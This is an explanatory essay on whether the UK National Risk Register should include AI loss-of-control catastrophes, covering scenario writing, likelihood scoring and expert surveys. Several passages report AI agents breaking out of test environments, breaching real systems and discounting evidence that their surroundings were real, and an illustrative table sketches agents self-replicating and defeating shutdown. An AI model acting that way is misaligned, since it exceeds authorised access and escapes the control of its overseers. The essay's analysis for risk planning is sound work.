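# Objections to listing speculative AI catastrophes in national risk registers

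## How a danger enters a national risk register, and where AI stands

A national risk register is a government's list of the emergencies it considers serious enough to plan for nationally. Each entry describes one danger, such as a flood, a pandemic or a cyber attack, and gives separate scores for its likelihood and the harm it would do. Planners use these scores to compare very different dangers and decide what to prepare for first. In the United Kingdom, the list is the National Risk Register (NRR), the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The government writes the NRR mainly for emergency planners, companies that run essential infrastructure, charities with a role in a crisis, and academics who can check the work.

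Some people want the list to include AI catastrophes. The main candidate is loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems act outside human oversight and control is hard or impossible to regain. The UK is a good test case because its government publishes the method behind the scores and an MP has put the question to ministers directly.

### How a river flood gets its score

River flooding is a very conventional hazard. The Cabinet Office's *Fluvial flooding*, an entry from the 2023 edition, describes rivers, streams and brooks overflowing their banks, mostly after intense rain, and warns that climate change will make such floods more frequent. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) explains in some detail the stages between that description and a score.

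A government department or other public body owns each risk and has to assess it. Angela Eagle, the security minister, defended this arrangement before the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in July 2026. She argued that the people who know a sector best should also think through its emergencies. She saw the alternative as a central body that had to be ready for everything but had no specialist knowledge (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026, a transcript that members and witnesses had not yet had the chance to correct).

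The owner then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after highly unlikely variations are excluded. The river flooding scenario in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) is a two-week flood in a large urban area that leaves people without services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The scenario is a planning tool, not a prediction of what will probably happen. Officials write more than one scenario when a hazard can take forms that would need quite different plans, so coastal, river and surface water floods each have their own.

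Officials next score likelihood, which is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a set period, called the assessment window. Rivers flood somewhere in Britain in most years, but the score for river flooding covers only a flood as bad as the one in the scenario. For accidents and natural hazards, the window is five years, and officials work from data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks such as terrorism, it is two years, because the threats change faster. Officials assess the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then convert the result into a percentage that can go on the same scale as the other risks.

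The owner assesses impact across seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, international relations and public behaviour. Each gets a score from 0 to 5, and officials combine these into one overall figure. The table shows the likelihood and impact scales, with deaths and economic cost as examples of the impact thresholds in the 2025 edition. Likelihood and impact get separate scores, so a danger can score 1 on one scale and 5 on the other.

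| Score | Likelihood within the window | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

Each likelihood band is roughly five times higher than the one below it. The top band starts at 25% because every event in the NSRA is fairly unlikely, and a scale that rose evenly to 100% would put nearly all of them in the bottom band.

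Experts from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the draft. They add missing information, point out uncertainties and help resolve inconsistent scores. Finally, officials plot the risk on a matrix of likelihood against impact. In the 2026 edition, river flooding has a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 4, which means a 1% to 5% chance, over five years, of a disaster in the second-highest impact band.

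The dot comes with a confidence rating, and lines extend from it in each entry to show how far the true values might lie from the central estimate. For the digital outage that the government added in 2026, the likelihood ranges from 1% to over 25% and the impact from moderate to catastrophic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The government listed the outage despite this uncertainty, which is relevant to the objection that AI risks are too uncertain to list.

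An entry also lists the capabilities that responders would need. Local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and health bodies (there are 38 in England), use the national assessment when they write registers for their own areas. The government also rehearses its response to some of the larger risks. Eagle mentioned Operation Pegasus, a big pandemic exercise in 2025, and a coming exercise for an attack on the homeland.

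The government lists a representative range of risks rather than every danger. It then plans for the consequences that many of them share, such as mass casualties or the loss of power, whatever the cause. A danger can therefore be missing from the register because officials think they have already covered its effects.

### Acute and chronic risks

Officials first have to decide whether a danger belongs in the register. The NRR covers acute risks, which are discrete events that may need an emergency response, such as a wildfire or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are continuing challenges that wear down the economy, security or way of life, usually over many years. Standard examples are climate change and antimicrobial resistance (the growing ability of microbes to survive the drugs that treat them). The government assesses chronic risks elsewhere and gives them no likelihood scores.

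It has two reasons. The first is practical. Emergency planners need a list of emergencies, whereas chronic risks usually call for a change of policy. The second concerns method and bears directly on AI. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025 as the companion to the register, says that chronic risks are systemic and enduring, which makes traditional assessment by probability and impact less effective. Climate change, for example, is already happening, so asking how likely it is to occur at least once in the next five years has no useful answer. The government instead assesses its 26 chronic risks using what it calls futures and systems thinking. Analysts describe the current evidence, sketch where each risk may go in the short and long term, and map how it connects with other risks.

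This argument is reasonable, but the division has not always been so firm. The NRR included chronic risks until 2020. Under older NSRA guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published among its evidence, officials were also meant to write reasonable worst-case scenarios for chronic risks, each describing an increase or decrease in the risk over a specified period. The examples were modern slavery and child sexual abuse. Scoring chronic risks was once standard practice, though awkward, and the government later decided that another method worked better.

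A chronic risk also doesn't rule out acute entries on the same subject. Climate change and changes in the nature of terrorism are chronic risks, but the register still includes river flooding and terrorist attacks. AI could conceivably be divided the same way, with its gradual effects on jobs and public trust treated as chronic and a sudden loss-of-control incident treated as acute. The government came close to saying so in the 2025 register, where it described the implications of AI advances as spanning both chronic and acute risks. Its argument about probability works well for the gradual effects but much less well for a discrete event, so keeping AI off the matrix altogether would require another argument.

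### Where AI stands

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July with 95 entries. Several of the additions concern computers. The government's guide to the edition lists a failure of digital resilience (which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024), a cyber attack on water infrastructure, and two risks to data infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine also lists a cyber attack on police systems. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) gives the most prominence to interference in the democratic process.

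None of these is an AI entry, and neither is any of the 89 risks in the 2025 edition. The government seems unlikely to have added a separate AI entry in 2026 without mentioning it in its own account of what was new. The contents of the classified NSRA are harder to judge, because the government keeps some highly sensitive risks out of the public version.

The system covers AI in two ways. The guide gives "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk. It also describes AI as something that makes acute risks worse, because attackers can use it to automate cyber attacks, which makes the attacks faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. Whenever officials update the assessments, the owners of acute risks have to show how AI and other chronic risks might contribute to them. In principle, better AI can therefore raise the score of a cyber attack without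 having a score of its own. The new entries for attacks on data, water and police systems each have a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact.

Loss of control is a separate risk from cyber attacks by people with better tools. In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an MP, asked the Cabinet Office whether the next edition of the register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis (2026) replied for the department on 25 February, in *Artificial Intelligence*, but did not say whether it would. He said that the government keeps all the risks in the register under review and already covers AI as a chronic risk in the Chronic Risks Analysis. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios.

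The AI chapter of the UK government's Chronic Risks Analysis never mentions loss of control over AI. It concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and opens with a warning that progress may outpace safety measures. It then covers biased outputs, data poisoning (planting harmful data to skew a model's results), disinformation, fraud, child abuse material, job losses and energy use. It lists unemployment and an AI arms race between countries as longer-term uncertainties, and it links AI to acute risks including the design of biological weapons and more sophisticated cyber attacks. Nearly all of these are things people do with AI or effects of AI on the economy.

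Of the documents Jarvis pointed Mohamed to, only the science department's register covers the scenario he asked about. Jarvis gave no scenario, score or assessment window from it, so the answer doesn't show how the department rates loss of control against a flood or a power cut, or whether it uses the same scales.

### The case for an entry, and the objections

Mohamed gave no reasons with the question, but ministers and MPs have since provided material for an argument, mostly while discussing AI policy in general. Kanishka Narayan, a minister at the science department, was asked in the same month how the government coordinates its preparedness for loss of control. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that "many experts" take the possibility seriously. Narayan also described research at the AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body, and a fund of up to £27 million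 for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. These measures are all about prevention. The answer contains no plan for what departments would do if prevention failed, which is what a register entry is supposed to prompt.

Events over the following months made the scenario less abstract. In a September statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) described a series of incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had worked alone for hours or days and taken consequential actions that their operators never intended. In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems. These incidents are good evidence that agents exceed their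 instructions, but much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because they don't show how often, if ever, such behaviour would lead to mass casualties.

However, supporters of an entry do not need to show that a catastrophe is likely. The register already includes a national power outage, which the government rates as low in likelihood and catastrophic in impact, and a pandemic caused by a pathogen not yet identified. An entry for loss of control would give the danger a named owner, a published scenario for outsiders to criticise and a list of the capabilities needed to respond. The government could reply that its general plans for blackouts and mass casualties would work whatever the cause. Those plans would help with the damage, but they would not cover how to regain control of the system causing it.

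Few critics have written directly against an AI entry, so most of the objections here come from broader arguments about risk registers, AI forecasts or AI policy. Judging by Jarvis's answer, the government regards AI as a chronic risk that other documents already cover. A second objection is that officials cannot write a credible worst case for an unprecedented event, since even their pandemic scenarios before COVID-19 assumed an illness like influenza. Others doubt that anyone can put a defensible percentage on loss of control, because experts disagree about the possible outcomes, their causes and their odds, a situation risk analysts call deep uncertainty. Even a sound estimate might mislead when placed on the matrix beside floods and heatwaves, because the assessment windows are short and the top impact band has no upper limit. Some critics of AI policy also fear that focusing on speculative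 catastrophes draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as fraud, biased decisions and abusive synthetic images.

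## Writing a worst case for something that has not happened

To write a reasonable worst-case scenario, officials have to separate the plausible from the highly unlikely. Data and models help them do this for a river flood. For a loss-of-control catastrophe, they would have to decide how far it spreads, how long it lasts and whether people ever regain control, with no past event to check their answers against. The objection is that the scenario they score would therefore be fiction.

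In *Dark Speculation*, a paper on AI risk analysis rather than registers, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can list all the possible events, let alone assign each one a probability. They contrast this with medicine, where regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like.

The choice of scenario largely determines the score. The table sketches three versions of loss of control. The events and figures are invented for illustration, and the impact scores use only the deaths and cost thresholds from the 2025 register.

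| Version | What happens | How it ends | Harm | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | An AI agent breaks out of a company's test system and disrupts a payments firm | Engineers shut it down after two days | No deaths, tens of millions of pounds | 2 |
| Severe | Agents copy themselves across several cloud providers and disable hospital and power systems in one region | Operators regain control after three weeks | Several hundred deaths, billions of pounds | 4 |
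| Extreme | AI systems take over essential infrastructure nationwide and defeat attempts to switch them off | Nobody regains control | Many thousands of deaths, tens of billions of pounds or more | 5 |

All three count as loss of control. The likelihood presumably falls as the harm grows, so switching from one version to another moves the dot on both axes of the matrix. Flood data narrow this choice considerably, but with AI it depends almost entirely on what the person writing the entry considers reasonable.

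### Reasonable to expect, or reasonable to plan for

Some of this vagueness affects every entry. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the House of Lords committee on risk planning called the reasonable worst case a "subjective judgement" that lies between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. Estimates can therefore differ widely, even for dangers with plenty of history. Sam Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, compared the financial crisis scenario in the 2020 register with other government estimates, and the register's version appeared to be ten times less likely and 10,000 times less damaging.

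Hilton, a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sent this evidence to the committee in February 2021. Hilton's main criticism was that officials choosing a scenario confuse how bad the danger could get with how much the government can reasonably prepare for. Hilton cited the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, who told MPs in 2011 that the worst case for influenza was a bird flu that spread between people and killed 60% of those who caught it. Officials thought this "almost unpreparable for", so they instead used the Spanish flu of 1918, which the NHS could plan for at a reasonable cost.

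Considering affordability when choosing a scenario is sensible, because a scenario that no hospital could cope with is little help to a hospital manager. The problem is that officials then plot the scenario on the matrix as if it measured the size of the danger, without telling readers that affordability influenced the choice. Hilton inferred this practice from published sources and presented it conditionally, but the government's own language also suggests it. Officials described these scenarios as "challenging yet plausible", and how challenging a scenario is depends partly on who has to respond to it.

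An AI entry would be very exposed to this problem. The extreme version in the table gives emergency planners almost nothing to do, so officials would probably replace it with something closer to the severe one. The register would then present loss of control as a bad regional emergency. People who fear human extinction would find that falsely reassuring, while sceptics would still think officials had made the scenario up.

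Hilton proposed borrowing a practice from companies, which write one scenario for the damage a risk could do without precautions and another for the damage it could do with them. They use the first to compare risks and the second to decide what they can tolerate. This would separate the size of the danger from the capacity to deal with it. The proposal is only a partial solution, because somebody would still have to decide how bad an AI catastrophe could be without precautions.

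### What happened with pandemics

Pandemic planning before COVID-19 is a good test of these worries because a real pandemic followed the scenarios. The 2017 register gave pandemic influenza and new infectious diseases the same likelihood score, four out of five, but very different estimates of harm. Influenza might give symptoms to half the population and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. A new infectious disease might make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. The House of Lords committee noted that by 18 November 2021 the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths with COVID-19 as the cause.

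The classified assessments were not much better. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, they assumed 200 deaths from a new disease in both 2014 and 2019, and between 101 and 1,000 in 2016. The Department of Health had based its scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, in which a coronavirus spread between countries but never reached pandemic scale. Its expert advisers considered another event like SARS probable, and warned that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The 2019 assessment still assumed 200 deaths even though officials had rehearsed a larger outbreak in 2016. That rehearsal, Exercise Alice, simulated the spread of MERS, another coronavirus, in Britain and raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment that came up again in 2020.

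Opponents of an AI entry can use this history to show how a single scenario misdirects planning. Officials assumed that influenza would represent every kind of pandemic, so they gave too little thought to the testing, tracing and isolation that a different disease might require. Similarly, if an AI entry described rogue agents attacking the power grid, departments might prepare for that and neglect a failure that began in banking or in the government's own computers. The influenza scenario left a large gap even though the officials who wrote it had three pandemics from the previous century to learn from.

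Supporters of an entry can point out that the figure of 100 deaths was a cautious estimate that stayed close to recent experience, and that it was too low by a factor of more than 1,600. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that SARS and MERS had made a pandemic-scale coronavirus foreseeable, and called the omission of that scenario a "fundamental error". It disagreed with several witnesses who had called COVID-19 a "black swan", a catastrophe so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. Hilton found the same reliance on recent experience in the treatment of volcanic ash. Officials added it to the national assessment in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in the two previous years, although records from the 1700s had long suggested that such an event was highly probable.

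The supporters have the stronger argument, although the analogy with pandemics has a limit. By 2017 researchers had published warnings that diseases other than influenza could kill millions, so officials had evidence and did not act on it. A sceptic can fairly ask whether similar evidence exists for AI. However, the pandemic record gives little support for the idea that leaving out a scenario is the safe choice. The remedy in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* is to stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios.

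Writing more scenarios takes more work. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessments from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that the unit did not realistically have the capacity to write several for pandemics. This would be a bigger problem for AI, because few officials have the necessary expertise. But the government already writes separate scenarios for floods that need different plans, and mild and severe versions of loss of control would need different plans too. A company's own engineers would mostly handle an agent loose in its systems, but agents spread across several cloud providers would need a national response.

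### How much evidence there is now

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, found little empirical evidence about the likelihood or consequences of AI catastrophes, and little rigorous modelling to take its place. That was a fair summary in 2024, but it now needs revising because AI agents repeatedly got into real computer systems without permission in 2026.

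In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Anthropic described four more cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The company had been testing how well its Claude models could carry out cyber attacks. It told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.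 It found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions in these cases.

Sceptics can blame these incidents on human mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, people asked the models to attack computers and gave them false information about where they were. People also made the configuration error. The damage was limited, and better test procedures might have prevented it. On this view, the incidents are ordinary software accidents and give officials no reason to write a scenario in which humanity loses control of AI.

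This reading is right about the causes, but its conclusion is too strong. Human error starts many industrial and computing accidents, and would very probably start a loss-of-control disaster too. But the models also contributed, because they had evidence that the systems were real and continued anyway. Safety engineers in other fields study near misses because the same fault can do far more harm in a more dangerous setting. An agent that ignores such evidence in a software repository might also ignore it in a hospital network.

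A precursor doesn't show how large the eventual failure could be, though. For an incident like these to become a national catastrophe, the agent would have to keep going after its operators tried to stop it, or spread before they noticed. It would have to reach systems whose failure kills people or costs billions, and stay there long enough to do that damage. Backups and manual controls would then have to fail as well. The 2026 incidents are strong evidence for the first step, an agent acting outside its limits. The months that passed before Australia learned of the breach also suggest that warnings can be slow to arrive. These cases offer very little evidence about the remaining steps.

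Officials could therefore write the mild version in the table mainly from experience. They could build the severe version by combining these incidents with what they know about cyber attacks and power failures, while stating which steps nobody has observed. The extreme version still rests mostly on argument, so the objection about missing evidence remains strong for that version.

### Writing the scenario anyway

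The register already includes a pandemic from an unidentified pathogen, often called "disease X", so it has at least one entry for a danger that nobody has seen. The government moved to more generic pandemic scenarios in 2022, after COVID-19 showed the weakness of planning for influenza alone. Epidemiologists don't know which pathogen will come next, but they know enough about diseases to vary how it might spread and kill within limits set by earlier outbreaks. Disease X is a useful precedent for an AI entry, but an imperfect one, because nobody has comparable limits for an AI system that escapes control.

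Carpenter and colleagues offer a method for cases where even the limits are missing, based on an existing practice in terrorism insurance. The US government sends insurers a detailed story about an attack that has never happened and asks what it would cost them. In one example, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, and the story includes the time, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers can estimate their losses because the story is so specific.

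For AI, an agency would write a similar story, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. The agency would combine their estimates with evidence from real events, publish the results and start again with a new story. The paper recommends stories that contain turning points, where a different decision by a person or a machine would have prevented the disaster. Turning points would be useful in a register because they show planners where to intervene.

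The paper also models what analysts miss when they rely on history. Let λ be the estimated frequency of an imagined type of catastrophe and ξ its average cost, so that the expected loss is λξ. An analyst who never writes scenarios notices only a share π of such events and so underestimates the expected loss by (1 − π)λξ. Suppose a catastrophe would cost £10 billion and happen once in 50 years. The expected loss is £200 million a year, and an analyst who notices only a quarter of such events underestimates it by £150 million a year.

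This result depends on the underwriters being right on average. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophe that hasn't happened provides no "reality check" on anyone's estimate. They treat the resulting errors as random, so the errors make the total less precise but don't shift the average. But fear could easily push all the estimates in the same direction, a danger the paper calls "hyperanxiety". Carpenter and colleagues think detailed, structured stories would help restrain excessive pessimism, but they offer a model and a proposal rather than a trial. The method is more convincing for writing scenarios than for scoring them.

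Carpenter and colleagues want the people who write the stories to be independent of the people who estimate the losses. That would also require a change in British practice, because the department that owns a risk currently does both.

A 2022 law required the US government to assess global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. Willis and colleagues studied AI alongside asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. For each risk, they examined how it could unfold, what harm it could do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence was. They gave frequencies where they had reliable ones, such as about once a century for an asteroid large enough to devastate a city and roughly once every 15,000 years for a supereruption. For AI they gave no figure and called the likelihood "deeply uncertain".

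They defended this choice by arguing that the six dangers arise in such different ways that comparing them mainly by probability would hide more than it revealed. A step-by-step account of how a disaster might unfold shows which parts analysts understand and which they don't. The study is therefore good evidence that a government can include AI in a national assessment without pretending to have data.

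The work by Willis and colleagues is less helpful to anyone who wants a conventional register entry, which has to list the capabilities that responders would need. They suggested ways to prevent AI catastrophes, such as human oversight of high-risk decisions and the ability to roll systems back, but under response and recovery they wrote "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. AI was the only one of the six dangers without any measure under that heading. Even for supervolcanoes, they recommended coordinating observations and warnings.

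### Planning for the consequences instead

If nobody can say what an AI catastrophe would look like, the government might do better to prepare for its effects than to write a scenario. A hospital without power needs generators whether the cause is a storm, a hostile state or an AI agent. Witnesses to the House of Lords committee made this argument about risks in general. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman pointed out that very different disasters often have similar knock-on effects, and suggested that officials start from those effects and work backwards. Oliver Letwin, a former minister, wanted a capacity to deal with the fallout from any event, whatever its cause.

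The difficulty of writing a worst case for something that has not happened is probably the most practical objection to an AI entry. The pandemic offers some support for it. Hilton observed that officials had planned for the specific influenza scenario instead of the consequences any serious disease would share. Broader planning would have made the choice of scenario matter less.

But the government's own recent statements make it hard to argue that general plans are enough. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 12 October 2026) said that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold "quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and that responding would take new expertise and capabilities. Emergency plans assume that officials have time to find out what is happening, call a meeting and send help, and that unaffected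 areas can help affected ones. Agents that disrupted many places within hours could make both assumptions false, even if every effect was familiar.

General plans also tend to deal with damage after it has occurred. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised pandemic planners for preparing to cope with mass illness and death without asking how to stop the disease from spreading. A government that prepared only for blackouts and hospital failures would risk the same mistake with AI, because backup generators would not stop an AI agent that was still moving through other networks.

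Another problem with using consequences as a substitute for scenarios is that officials derive the common consequences from the dangers in the national assessment. They find the effects that several dangers share and estimate the greatest plausible scale and duration of each. If the assessment has no AI scenario, the unusual speed and breadth of an AI incident cannot affect those estimates. The classified version may contain such a scenario, but nothing in the published edition suggests it.

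Opponents of an entry can reply that the government is already doing the necessary work elsewhere. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and the government is looking at ways to identify and report near misses. These reports could supply some of the evidence that scenario writers now lack. The government may also strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, which it said include loss of control. But most of this work had only just begun in October, and the Cabinet Office did not mention an entry in the register. Without one, local resilience forums would need another way to learn what the specialists find.

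## Scoring likelihood and comparing AI with other hazards

Once officials have a scenario, they estimate how likely it is to happen within the assessment window. For a steady hazard, the length of the window makes little difference to the score. A flood with a 1% chance each year has about a 2% chance over two years and 5% over five, so it scores 3 either way.

AI systems are becoming more capable, so the chance of losing control of them may rise each year. In an invented example, a scenario has a 0.05% chance of happening in the first year, and that chance doubles every year after.

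| Window | Chance of at least one event | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.15% | 1 |
| Five years | 1.5% | 3 |
| Ten years | 43% | 5 |

All three rows describe the same danger. The UK does not use a ten-year window, so officials would score this scenario 1 or 3, depending on whether they classed it as malicious.

### Malicious or accidental

The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) defines a malicious risk as one that a person or group intends to carry out, and a non-malicious risk as one that involves no human intent. An AI system that escaped its operators' control would therefore count as non-malicious, and officials would assess its likelihood over five years. Malicious risks are assessed over a shorter period because they change rapidly, but that reason applies at least as much to AI as to terrorism. Some cases would also fall between the two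 classes. For example, a criminal might release an AI agent to steal money, then lose control of it and cause a catastrophe they did not intend.

The methods for estimating likelihood don't fit well either. There is no historical data on loss-of-control catastrophes, and nobody can gather intelligence on the intentions of a system that doesn't exist yet.

The Cabinet Office acknowledged that its method tended to place malicious risks towards the likely end of the matrix, even though officials had less confidence in those scores. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the House of Lords committee that the difference in methods between malicious and other risks could produce "a potentially skewed planning and funding system". Classifying loss of control as malicious might therefore raise its likelihood score because of the method, but also lower it because of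 the shorter assessment window.

The government has also changed how far ahead it assesses risks. Before 2019 it ran one assessment that covered domestic emergencies over the next five years and another that covered wider security risks over the next 20. It then merged them, and Hilton complained that the merged assessment covered only two years and had lost much of the long-term thinking. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible, argued that officials could describe a risk in more detail over a shorter period. Vallance disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

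In 2021 the House of Lords committee recommended a five-year window, plus a 15-year assessment for some risks, including the most significant and the least likely. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 register shows that the government had by then returned to five years for non-malicious risks but kept two years for malicious ones.

Regular updates make a short assessment window less of a problem. In the invented example, officials who repeated the assessment three years later would find a 12% chance over the next five years and raise the score from 3 to 4. This works only if departments can prepare in the time that remains, and training people to contain a rogue AI system might take years. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute suggested to the committee that officials should also assess a risk's "velocity", or how fast it can go from unlikely to likely. This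 seems very useful for AI, because planners would see the danger growing while its score was still low.

### Whether anyone can supply the number

The example began with an invented figure because nobody has a reliable one. People rolling a die don't know what will come up, but they agree on the six possible results and their odds. Experts on loss of control don't agree on either the possible results or the odds. This lack of agreement makes the uncertainty deep, and more careful arithmetic doesn't remove it.

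*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), argued in detail against relying on such numbers. They wrote about estimates of human extinction and about policy in general, not about risk registers. They argued that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that all three fail for AI.

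Inductive estimates come from similar past cases, as when a car insurer looks at accidents among drivers in the same city. Forecasters have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Deductive estimates come from a model that people have good reason to trust. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as their energy increases, so they can estimate how often a catastrophic impact would occur even though nobody has seen one. No comparable model exists for AI catastrophes, because the main unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it.

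That leaves subjective judgement, and experts disagree widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022 in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods that have worked well in geopolitics, tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The estimate at the 75th percentile of AI experts was at least 100 times the estimate at the 25th percentile of superforecasters.

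Track records can't settle disagreements about the likelihood of AI catastrophe, because a forecaster could exaggerate rare disasters for a whole career without anyone being able to prove it. Narayanan and Kapoor compared a hypothetical forecaster who always gives the true probability with another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculated that reliably showing the first to be better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

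The argument is clearly strong when applied to a register, because a range from 0.1% to 10% covers four of the five likelihood columns and an official could place the risk almost anywhere on the scale. However, the range for the digital outage that the government added in 2026 already covers three columns.

The argument is also weaker when applied to registers rather than policy. Narayanan and Kapoor worried that governments would use speculative numbers to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly. They held that a state must be able to explain such decisions to the people they burden. A register entry may influence spending, but it bans nothing, so it needs less justification. A register would also cover a smaller event over a few years, not extinction by 2100. The agent incidents of 2026 provide the first few past cases for judging the likelihood of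 a mild loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is still very hard to answer for an extreme one.

### What 272 experts said

Some researchers accept that the evidence is poor and conclude that experts should estimate more carefully. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 estimates covering 13 kinds of existential hazard and found no single best method. In one case, two groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, and their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Beard and colleagues recommended wider use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds.

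In late 2025, a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The panel included academics, policymakers, staff from AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. For risks within their expertise, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy.

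On average, the panel estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments took no additional precautions. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design or self-replication. Misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that their developers didn't intend, is probably the closest match to loss of control. The panel's estimate for it was about 17%, or 9% with practical and cost-effective precautions. Even with those precautions, none of the 24 estimates fell below 5%.

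A UK official who took these figures at face value would give each of the 24 risks a likelihood score of 4, the same as a pandemic from an unidentified pathogen. Either AI is extraordinarily dangerous or the experts' percentages are poorly calibrated, meaning that events they call 10% likely happen much more or less often than 10% of the time.

Poor calibration probably explains much of it. The 24 risks range from weapons of mass destruction to toxic online content, and it would be surprising if they all had a 5% to 25% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They also acknowledge that the thresholds might not be equivalent and that some experts may have focused on one kind of harm, such as financial loss. A $100 billion loss spread across the world economy is much easier to imagine than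 a million deaths. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they were using much stricter definitions, in one case 800 million deaths.

The results are still evidence of danger. After reading each other's reasoning, the experts did not consider catastrophe remote, and they thought precautions would help. This makes it harder to justify a score of 1 for AI risk as a whole, but it doesn't establish a 4 for any particular loss-of-control scenario. Saeri and colleagues also warn against inferring a high combined probability from the 18 risks, because they did not assess it and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

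The study's harms are also global, while the UK government describes its register as covering risks that may directly affect the UK and its interests. Britain has a little under 1% of the world's people and about 3% of its economy. If the harm fell evenly, a million deaths worldwide would include more than 8,000 in Britain, well inside the top impact band. A $100 billion loss would cost Britain two or three billion pounds, one band below the top. A real catastrophe wouldn't be spread evenly, so officials would have to estimate the British share separately. Several of the study's risks, such as rising inequality and the concentration of power, are also gradual changes, which officials would assess in the chronic analysis instead of the register.

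### Forecasts of progress and forecasts of catastrophe

Supporters of higher estimates can point out that forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. In the 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cited, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI experts gave it about a 9% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

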